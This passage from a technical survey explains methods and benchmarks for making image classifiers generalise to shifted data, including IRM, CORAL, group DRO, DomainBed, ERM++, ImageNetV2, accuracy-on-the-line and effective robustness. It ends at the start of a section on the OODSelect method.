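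$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big]$$

$R^e(\Phi)$ is the network's average loss in training domain $e$, and $w$ is a multiplier on its output, fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether scaling the output up or down slightly would reduce the loss in that domain. If it would, the training objective includes a penalty weighted by $\lambda$.

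The output works like the logarithm of the odds for a class. In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so the best output for a network that uses only colour is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second. No single value is best in both, so the network can't avoid the penalty. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both domains, so ln 3 ≈ 1.10 is the best output in both for a network that uses only shape. Arjovsky and colleagues' IRM network reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain, against 17.1% for ordinary training.

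IRM assumes that the useful relation will still hold in the unseen domain and that the spurious ones already vary among the training domains. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both training domains, the penalty would not have favoured shape over colour. Two domains happened to be enough for the coloured digits, but the guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models requires more domains as the size of the representation grows.

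### Matching feature distributions

Another family tries to make the domains indistinguishable inside the network. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, penalise differences in how features vary together. If a layer has $d$ features, and the covariance matrices $C_A$ and $C_B$ record how each pair of them varies in domains A and B, the penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_A-C_B\|_F^2$$

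The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean that we square every entry of the difference and add up the squares. Suppose two features each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8 in one domain and 0 in the other. The covariance matrices differ by 0.8 in two entries, so the penalty is (0.64 + 0.64)/16 = 0.08. The network minimises this penalty together with its classification loss, because it could minimise the penalty alone by giving every image the same features, which would reduce it to zero.

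Sun and Saenko devised CORAL for domain adaptation, where it raised average accuracy on a dataset of office objects from 70.1% to 72.1%. DomainBed provides no images from the new domain, so its version of CORAL matches the training domains to one another in their means as well as their covariances. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL may miss structure that covariances do not capture.

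Adversarial training in this context means something different from training on images altered to cause errors. In domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), a second network $D$ tries to tell from the features which domain an image came from, while the main network tries to classify the image and make $D$ fail:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \max_{D}\ \big[R(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda\,L_{\text{domain}}(D\circ\Phi)\big]$$

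Here $w$ is the classifier on top of the features $\Phi$, and $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the second network's loss.

Both methods assume that features which look alike across the training domains will also look alike, and mean the same, in the unseen one. This can go wrong when the domains differ in content. If one wildlife camera films mostly deer and another mostly rabbits, making their features match could blur the difference between deer and rabbits. Arjovsky and colleagues object to distribution matching on these grounds. Matching features separately within each class deals with differing class frequencies, but they point out that it still fails if the mix within a class changes, for example if the proportion of 3s among the low digits differs between domains.

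### Minimising the worst domain's loss

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss with the loss of the worst group in the training data:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ R_g(f)$$

This method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), assumes that the test data are a mixture of the training groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the worst of them. DomainBed uses the training domains as groups, so this bound doesn't cover sketches, which are not a mixture of photographs, art and cartoons. It doesn't help with the coloured digits either, because in any mixture of the two training domains colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time and shape only 75%.

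Group DRO can do very well when its assumption holds. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst of the four groups. On celebrity faces, where the task was to identify hair colour and few of the blond people were men, ordinary training reached 41.1% in the worst group.

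At first group DRO also got 41.1% on the faces, the same as ordinary training. A large network can fit every training image, so the loss is close to zero in every group and there is nothing to trade off between them. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0% on the birds and 88.3% on the faces. Stopping early made ordinary training worse, so the fair comparison is with its results without early stopping, 60.0% and 41.1%. Group DRO still beat these by 26 and 47 points, though its average accuracy was three or four points lower. But the test contained the same four groups as the training data, and the team knew which group each training image belonged to.

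### Mixing and altering images

The last family changes the images and keeps the ordinary loss. Inter-domain mixup blends two training images from different domains, along with their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=m\,x_i+(1-m)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=m\,y_i+(1-m)\,y_j$$

With $m$ = 0.7, a photograph of a dog blended with a sketch of a horse counts as 70% dog and 30% horse. Mixup makes sense if the unseen domain lies between the training domains. Other alterations, such as SagNet's random styles, help if they resemble the way the new domain differs from the training domains.

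DomainBed randomly crops, mirrors and changes the colours of all training images except the digits, and turns a tenth of them grey. It does this for every method, including ordinary training, so the "ordinary" baseline already has some of what this family offers. Turning the coloured digits grey would have removed the misleading colour cue that methods are supposed to learn to ignore.

### Fourteen methods under equal conditions

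DomainBed starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for every dataset except the digit datasets, which use a smaller network. For each method and each test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. With the three repetitions, they trained 58,000 networks. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for six of the methods, under three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations.

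| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on a held-out training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Inter-domain mixup | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |

In the first column, the other eight methods range from 63.3% to 67.2%. Only four of the thirteen special methods did better than ordinary training, and CORAL did best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method beats ordinary training by more than one point, although CORAL leads by 1.8 points in the second column. They found none of the improvements statistically significant. CORAL's 1.8-point lead comes mostly from the noisier datasets, including Terra Incognita, where it leads by five points and the two standard errors are 1.7 and 1.4.

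Averaging over all seven datasets makes the methods look more alike than they are, because nearly all of them score about the same on the two digit datasets. On the other five, CORAL beats ordinary training every time in the first column, by 1.3 points on average, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend it as an alternative to ordinary training. IRM's deficit comes almost entirely from DomainNet, where it scored 33.9% against 40.9% for ordinary training. Without DomainNet, IRM averages 70.6% and ordinary training 70.9%. IRM's standard error on DomainNet was 2.8 points, against 0.1 for ordinary training, so some of its runs probably went badly wrong.

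The RSC method had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, the best at the time, but it scored 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly less than ordinary training. Many earlier papers had used ResNet-18. Replacing it with the larger ResNet-50 raised ordinary training's average on the five datasets without digits from 58.0% to 63.3%, a bigger gain than any special method achieved. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that these results do not refute the earlier work, since a better implementation of some rival method might still beat ordinary training.

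### Choosing the final network

A developer who has trained 20 networks has to pick one without labelled images from the new domain. The simplest rule is to set aside a fifth of the images in each training domain and pick the network that does best on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones. Another rule imitates the real task. For each combination of settings, the developer trains several networks, each with a different training domain left out, and picks the settings that do best on the left-out domains. This assumes that old and new domains come from a common source, and it gives each trial network one fewer domain to learn from. With this rule, ordinary training's average falls by 3.4 points. About two of those points come from Coloured MNIST, which has only three domains, so each trial network learns from just one.

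The remaining rule picks the network that does best on labelled images from the test domain. This breaks the premise of the task, because a developer who had such images could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the rule for comparison but do not consider it valid. To limit the advantage, they checked each candidate only once, at the end of its training. Ordinary training still scored about two points higher under this rule, a gain as large as most of the differences between methods. Researchers who tune their own method this way, and the baseline by a valid rule, can therefore report an improvement that the method did not produce.

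Results on Coloured MNIST depend heavily on the rule for choosing networks. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose networks by their accuracy on validation images from the training domains, all fourteen methods, including IRM, scored about 10% in the domain with the reversed colours. A network that uses colour gets about 85% on the validation images and one that uses shape gets at most 75%, so this rule rejects the network that IRM is supposed to find. When they chose networks by accuracy on the test domain, IRM averaged 67.7% over the three domains, against 57.8% for ordinary training. IRM could apparently learn to ignore colour, but the validation scores did not identify the settings that made it do so.

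Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Their procedure has since become common. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) and *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) both use only the training domains to choose networks, and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses DomainBed's five non-digit datasets and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares its method with DomainBed's unmodified ordinary training and does not copy scores from other papers.

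### Why the methods come out so close

The results can't establish that the special objectives don't work, partly because the test makes a near-tie likely. Several methods are almost the same as ordinary training when their penalty has a weight near zero, and the search includes small weights. If a penalty lowers accuracy on the training domains, the usual selection rule will tend to pick a network in which the penalty had little effect.

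*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares objectives more cleanly by freezing the pretrained network, so that all methods work from the same features. Ordinary training and IRM both get 62.2% on PACS and differ by less than half a point on VLCS and Office-Home. The paper's own method scores two to four points higher than earlier ones, so the choice of objective may still matter. But 62% on PACS is far below the 85.5% that ordinary training reaches in DomainBed when it can adjust the whole network.

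Another reading is that the datasets rarely contain the harmful spurious correlations that the methods address. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe Coloured MNIST as the only one of the seven in which the domain changes how images relate to labels. In the others, it mostly changes what the images look like. They also doubt that the tasks are realistic or even possible. Someone who needed to classify cartoons would do better to label a few, and it is unclear why a network trained only on photographs should be able to classify them.

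### Label noise, in theory and in practice

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, looked for conditions under which the special methods should win, and found one in label noise. Suppose there are $n$ training images and two possible labels. A spurious feature matches the true label in a share $\gamma$ of the images, and a share $\eta$ of the labels have been flipped at random. A large network can fit all the images by learning one feature and memorising the exceptions. If it learns the true feature, it has to memorise $n\eta$ images. If it learns the spurious one, it has to memorise $n[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta]$. The difference is

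$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 training images and a spurious feature that is right 99% of the time, a network that uses the true feature instead has 10 fewer images to memorise if there is no label noise, but only 5 fewer if a quarter of the labels are wrong. Memorising requires larger parameters, and the usual training procedure favours solutions with small ones, so noise weakens the bias towards the true feature, especially if the spurious one is easier to learn. More data strengthens that bias again. Qiao and Low prove a version of this for linear classifiers.

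IRM resists the effect because its penalty discourages very confident outputs, which a network needs in order to memorise a wrong label. V-REx, a related method that penalises differences in loss between domains, also resists it. On Coloured MNIST, both methods clearly beat ordinary training once Qiao and Low added enough noise, but ordinary training did about as well when there was almost none. A quarter of the labels in the original dataset are flipped, so its dramatic result is probably due to noise as well as colour.

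The advantage did not carry over to real images. Qiao and Low flipped 25% of the training labels in PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. Average accuracy across the four datasets was 62.5% for ordinary training, 59.9% for IRM, 61.8% for V-REx and 64.0% for mixup. IRM scored lowest even though they had chosen the networks using images from the test domain, which had helped IRM so much on the coloured digits.

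They suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need less training, so they memorise less. In real photographs, the spurious feature may be no easier to learn than the true one. The training domains may also be too similar for IRM to detect which links vary. The strength of the colour link differs by ten points between Coloured MNIST's training domains. The strength of the spurious link differed by less than two points in two datasets, of birds and faces, that Qiao and Low divided into domains.

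### Improving ordinary training instead

The third reading is that tuning and pretraining matter more than the objective. The best evidence for it is ERM++, by Teterwak and colleagues, which keeps the ordinary loss but changes the rest of the training procedure. It trains until accuracy on the validation images stops improving, then retrains on all the images, including the validation images. It also starts from better pretrained parameters and fits the new final layer before adjusting the others.

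The most important change was weight averaging. Instead of keeping the parameters $\theta_T$ from the last training step, the method uses their average over the whole run:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t$$

The average includes parameters from early in training, so it stays closer to the pretrained network and loses less of what that network had learned. It also behaves somewhat like a group of networks whose predictions are combined.

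On the five datasets without digits, a ResNet-50 averaged 64.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 68.9% with ERM++. The best earlier combination of special methods had reached 68.1%. Without weight averaging, ERM++ fell to 65.9%. SWAD, an earlier form of weight averaging, had by itself raised ordinary training to 66.9%, and adding CORAL brought only another 0.4 points.

ERM++'s lead over the best rival is less secure than its gain over ordinary training. With the older pretrained parameters that most rivals used, ERM++ gets 67.6%, slightly less than the best rival's 68.1%. Teterwak and colleagues also picked the new starting parameters because they gave the best results on the benchmark, which is a mild form of choosing on the test domain. Special methods can still improve the result, since combining ERM++ with MIRO, which keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, gave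 69.4%.

Pretraining has a larger effect than any of this. A vision transformer trained with ERM++ averaged 65.3% accuracy when it started from ImageNet pretraining, 76.9% from CLIP and 78.6% from DINOv2. Teterwak and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet was not the main influence on the results, contrary to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's guess. One ResNet-50 with 80.4% on ImageNet averaged 62.3% on the five datasets, while another with 76.1% averaged 66.6%.

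Training on a benchmark's domains can add almost nothing to the accuracy of a strong pretrained network. CLIP gets 96.1% on PACS zero-shot, and 96.2% after ERM++ has trained it on the three domains not used for testing. PACS may no longer be a test of unseen domains for a network trained on data from the web. Training helps much more on Terra Incognita, where CLIP gets 23.1% zero-shot and 59.5% after training.

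### Video, sound and vibration

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made the same comparison for systems that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, has six datasets and three tasks: recognising actions in video, diagnosing faults in motors from vibration and sound, and judging the sentiment of recorded speakers. It compares ordinary training with eight special methods on 95 combinations of training and test domains. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and used the training domains to choose among these. They trained 7,402 networks in all, including some trained on the test domain itself to show what accuracy was possible.

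| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

The two action results are for video with sound. Dong and colleagues call the improvements marginal and stress that no method performs best in every case. MBCD, which did best on the kitchen videos, came last on motor faults, below ordinary training.

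Some of these gains are more than marginal. MOOSA, which adds extra training tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another and solving jigsaw puzzles, beat ordinary training on average accuracy in all ten comparisons that used several training domains, by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. Picking it as the best of eight methods after the fact exaggerates the gain, but no method in DomainBed had as good a record. Most of the gap to networks trained on the test domain remains.

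Dong and colleagues also tried large pretrained models zero-shot. On actions by people, animals and cartoon figures, the largest CLIP model they tested scored 91.1%, twenty points more than MOOSA and almost as much as a network trained on the test domain. In the kitchens, the same model scored 33.0%, little more than half the score of ordinary training. Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal chat model, had the best zero-shot result there, at 39.7%.

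## A second ImageNet test: does a higher score carry over?

DomainBed tests networks on a new style of picture or a new location. A milder test uses new photographs collected in the same way as the old ones. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning networks to do well on ImageNet's test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images, now called ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Every network they tried did worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

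### Repeating the procedure

The team took photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied much of ImageNet, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Mechanical Turk workers looked at 48 images at a time and picked those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency. For each class, the team chose new images with the same spread of selection frequencies as the original test images, so that both sets would be about equally easy to recognise.

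| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (older than deep networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most networks. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% with which the best entry had won the 2013 ImageNet competition. A straight line fits the top-1 results well:

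$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

### Why the scores fell

Chance can't explain a drop of this size, because a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted the networks to the particular images in the old test, later networks should have gained less on new images than on old ones. The result is evidence against the most damaging kind of overfitting, but Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every network's score by a similar amount.

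They thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. From the same pool of candidates they built two more test sets, using images that workers had picked more often. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the ImageNet score on the matched set, 3.2 points below it on a set of images with selection frequencies of at least 70%, and 2.1 points above it on a set of the most frequently picked images. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, but average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last.

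The matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class, is noisy because only about ten workers saw it. Most Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so if eight workers out of ten picked one, that score is probably too high. An ImageNet image with the same score had already passed an earlier selection, so its score is more likely to be too low. Matching images by these scores therefore makes the new set harder than the original.

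In a simplified model of this process, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the new set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool, where $n$ is the number of workers per image and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the pool. With ten workers per image and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, 29% of the new set resembles the pool. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for this difference, they estimate that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remain. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points, so the estimate depends on the statistical method.

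Another explanation for the drop is that many photographs have more than one correct label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, report that about 48% of ImageNetV2's images have several valid labels, against 16% of ImageNet's. When they accepted any valid label, the drop across 315 networks shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and for 78 networks it was less than one point.

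This comparison may overstate the effect, because the extra labels for the two datasets came from different projects. If the ImageNetV2 project accepted extra labels more readily, more answers would count as correct on that dataset. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each dataset found a much smaller difference, 34.4% against 30.0%. The two explanations may also overlap, so subtracting both effects from the original drop would be wrong. Still, most of the drop probably reflects how people chose and labelled the images.

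### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated how widely the straight-line pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. They tested each model on the distribution it was trained on and on a shifted one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. The table gives some of the results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the scores on the shifted distribution that the line accounts for, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes.

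| Training data | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | a new set from the same source | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
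| Wildlife cameras, trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In the cases Miller and colleagues examined in detail, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

The lines are straightest when both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The scale has no upper limit, and going from 98% to 99% is a larger step on it than going from 50% to 51%.

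Recht and colleagues had suggested one way such a line could arise. Suppose that images vary in difficulty, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a network of skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Averaging over the images gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

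A second test set has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but each network's skill $s$ stays the same. Both probit scores are then linear functions of $s$, so each is also a linear function of the other. Recht and colleagues offer this model as an illustration and do not claim it is the true cause. The model assumes that the same kind of skill matters on both test sets, which would be false if one network relied on the grass in a picture and another on the cow.

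The choice of scale also affects whether newer networks look more robust. PNASNet lost 10.7 percentage points on ImageNetV2 and AlexNet lost 12.5, so the newer network seems more robust. On the probit scale, however, PNASNet fell from 0.95 to 0.59 and AlexNet from 0.16 to −0.15, so the newer network lost slightly more. The smaller drop in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that newer networks are more robust.

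### Where the line breaks

Some shifts gave no clear line. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures, meaning that its values at different pixels varied together as they do in the pictures. This fits their mathematical model, in which a line appears if the shift rescales the variation in the data but not if it changes its pattern.

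A different split of the wildlife photographs gave a less regular trend. Networks with the same in-distribution accuracy scored very differently on tissue slides from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can even reverse among networks that have memorised wrong labels.

### Predicting the order and predicting the level

A benchmark can predict which network will do better in a new setting without predicting how well either will do. Suppose network A scores 80% on ImageNet and network B scores 75%, and both change by the average amount on each of Recht and colleagues' three test sets. A would still lead B by five percentage points on each set, although both scores would have changed.

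| | ImageNet | Matched set | Selection frequency of at least 70% | Most frequently picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80.0% | 68.2% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Network B | 75.0% | 63.2% | 71.8% | 77.1% |

A is five points ahead on every set, so the ImageNet scores are enough to choose between the networks. But they don't settle whether A is accurate enough for a job that requires 75%, because A meets that requirement on two of the new sets and misses it on the third. The ranking can also change while the average stays the same. If A scored 75% on another set and B scored 80%, their average would match the one on ImageNet, but B would be ahead.

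Predicting a network's accuracy in a new setting requires knowing the line for that setting, and fitting the line normally takes labelled images from there. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to do without the labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer tends to follow a similar one, and this rate can be measured on unlabelled images. But like any method that uses only unlabelled images, it can't detect whether the correct labels have changed.

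### Effective robustness

If networks that score higher on ImageNet usually score higher on new data too, a higher score on new data does not show that a training method has made a network more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one network whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second network is more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy fell by nearly three times as much.

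Their solution is to fit a line to networks with ordinary training and measure how far a network $f$ lies above it. If $\beta$ is the accuracy that the line predicts, effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f))$$

The ImageNetV2 line predicts 68.6% for a network with 80% on ImageNet. If the network gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

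A change that makes a network worse can raise its effective robustness. If a network with 80% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 replaced half of its answers with random guesses, its scores would fall to about 40% and 34.5%. Judging by the weakest methods in the table of ranks, a network with 40% on ImageNet would normally get about 28% on ImageNetV2, so the damaged network has gained about six points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much an intervention changes the same network's accuracy on the new data. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

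One study tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Most methods for improving robustness gave little or no benefit on unaltered photographs from new sources, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Adversarially trained networks did better on one test, which scores a network by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. They averaged 6.7 points above what their standard ImageNet accuracy predicted (effective robustness). But adversarially trained ResNet-50s averaged 8.5 points lower on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50 (relative robustness), so the ordinary network was still the better choice.

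Robustness to artificial changes was a poor guide to robustness on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, and −0.05 with effective robustness on images altered by an attacker to cause errors. This may be partly because accurate networks hardly differed in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where the largest gains were about two points, so there was little to predict. On artistic depictions, however, a method that combines several artificial alterations of the training images gained 11.2 points of effective robustness, consistent with the benefits of stylised training on similar pictures.

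Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always work. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points on the natural shifts between datasets, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images lost 0.2. Training on random subsets of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness, which suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the amount.

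### Why CLIP rose above the line

OpenAI's CLIP was a much larger exception. It lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, where ordinary ImageNet networks lose about 12. CLIP differed from them in several ways, including its 400 million training images, its use of captions and its zero-shot method of classification. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

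To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They trained one network on the images with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both networks fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP, so captions alone did not make the network more robust.

They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping a varied collection of images and removing most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without their text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP-type network trained on all the images and captions. The two networks had similar effective robustness,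 and both were above the ImageNet line.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble varied data. The experiments support this well for small networks, but these networks are much less accurate than CLIP, and captions could matter more with 400 million training images.

The result also affects how to interpret the line, because ImageNet's test images are in-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet but not for zero-shot CLIP. The ImageNet-trained network therefore has an advantage on the old test that it partly loses on the new one. Miller and colleagues found evidence of this when they used ImageNet networks to classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks lost less accuracy between the old CIFAR-10 test and the new one than networks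 trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. The drop therefore seems to come partly from fitting the old data and partly from harder new pictures.

Captions may still have some effect of their own. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many networks, and 14 of the 15 with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy had learned from images and text. The best scored 0.87, against 0.79 for the best network trained on a large set of images without labels or captions. The paper attributes part of the difference to language, since both groups had large training sets. But sets of similar size can contain very different images, and the comparison uses plain accuracy, so it doesn't overturn Fang and colleagues' controlled result.

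### Three thousand similar networks

*Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the straight-line results. Ho and colleagues tested 3,000 vision-transformer designs on eight shifted datasets and compared their rankings on each with their rankings on ImageNet. The rankings agreed best on ImageNet-P, which contains ordinary test images with small changes. They agreed fairly weakly on the other seven, which include sketches, stylised pictures and computer-generated objects. Ho and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy is not a very good indicator of accuracy under stronger shifts.

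The kind of shift is probably part of the reason, but so is the similarity of the networks. ImageNet accuracy varied by only 1.4 points on average within each of the three families of designs, and a narrow range of scores lowers $R^2$ even when the line and the scatter around it stay the same. Suppose that accuracy on new data follows a line with a slope of 1, with random scatter of one point. $R^2$ is 100/101, or 0.99, if the networks' ImageNet scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, if the standard deviation is half a point.

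The designs in each family also shared parameters from one large trained network, so they are less independent than 3,000 separately trained networks would be. Three of the eight datasets contain images chosen because existing networks failed on them, which can distort rankings. One of these, ImageNet-A, consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that weaker networks scored close to zero on ImageNet-A, while stronger ones gained at least eight points on it for each extra point on ImageNet.

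The study still matters to a developer choosing among similar designs. Accuracy on the shifted datasets varied by 3.8 points on average, and by almost 12 in one case, among networks with nearly the same ImageNet scores.

### When the standard benchmark is enough

The strongest argument for relying on ImageNet is that its scores have predicted almost perfectly how very different networks rank on new photographs, while most methods designed for robustness have done no better on those photographs than the linear trend predicts. Miller and colleagues add that a linear trend found for one shift often appears for related ones, as it did for several new versions of CIFAR-10. If the trend holds in a new setting, a developer can choose the network with the highest benchmark score without guessing how the setting will differ.

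This works only if the candidates had similar training data, since CLIP and an ImageNet network with the same score can lie on different lines. Their scores must also differ by more than the usual scatter around the line. For example, PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on ImageNet but tied on ImageNetV2. Finally, there must be evidence that a line exists for this kind of shift, since the results for noisy pictures and hospital slides show that it may not.

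Even then, the benchmark can only rank the models. To estimate a model's accuracy in the new setting, a developer could label 400 random images from it. This would measure an accuracy near 70% to within about 4.5 points, which is enough to tell 82% from 68%, although the setting would then no longer be untested.

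## Averages that hide failures within a shifted test set

Labelling a few hundred images from a new setting gives a good estimate of a model's average accuracy there, but the average can hide a group of images that the model nearly always gets wrong. Suppose a developer has 1,000 images from a new setting. In 900 of them the usual link between background and label holds, as with cows on grass, and in the other 100 it reverses, as with cows on sand. One model relies on shape and is right on 80% of each group. Another relies on the background and is right on 95% of the 900 but only 5% of the 100.

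| Model | 900 usual images | 100 reversed images | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 720 right (80%) | 80 right (80%) | 800 right (80%) |
| Background | 855 right (95%) | 5 right (5%) | 860 right (86%) |

A developer who goes by the average will choose the background model, which fails on almost all of the reversed images.

A straight-line plot can hide the same failure across many models. Suppose each model follows the background on a share $b$ of images and the shape on the rest, and that all the in-distribution images are of the usual kind. As $b$ goes from 0 to 1, in-distribution accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and accuracy on the 1,000 shifted images rises from 80% to 86%. A plot of one against the other is an exactly straight rising line, even though accuracy on the 100 reversed images falls from 80% to 5%.

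In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that several standard benchmarks contain hidden groups of this kind. They built a search method, OODSelect, to find them.

### How OODSelect works

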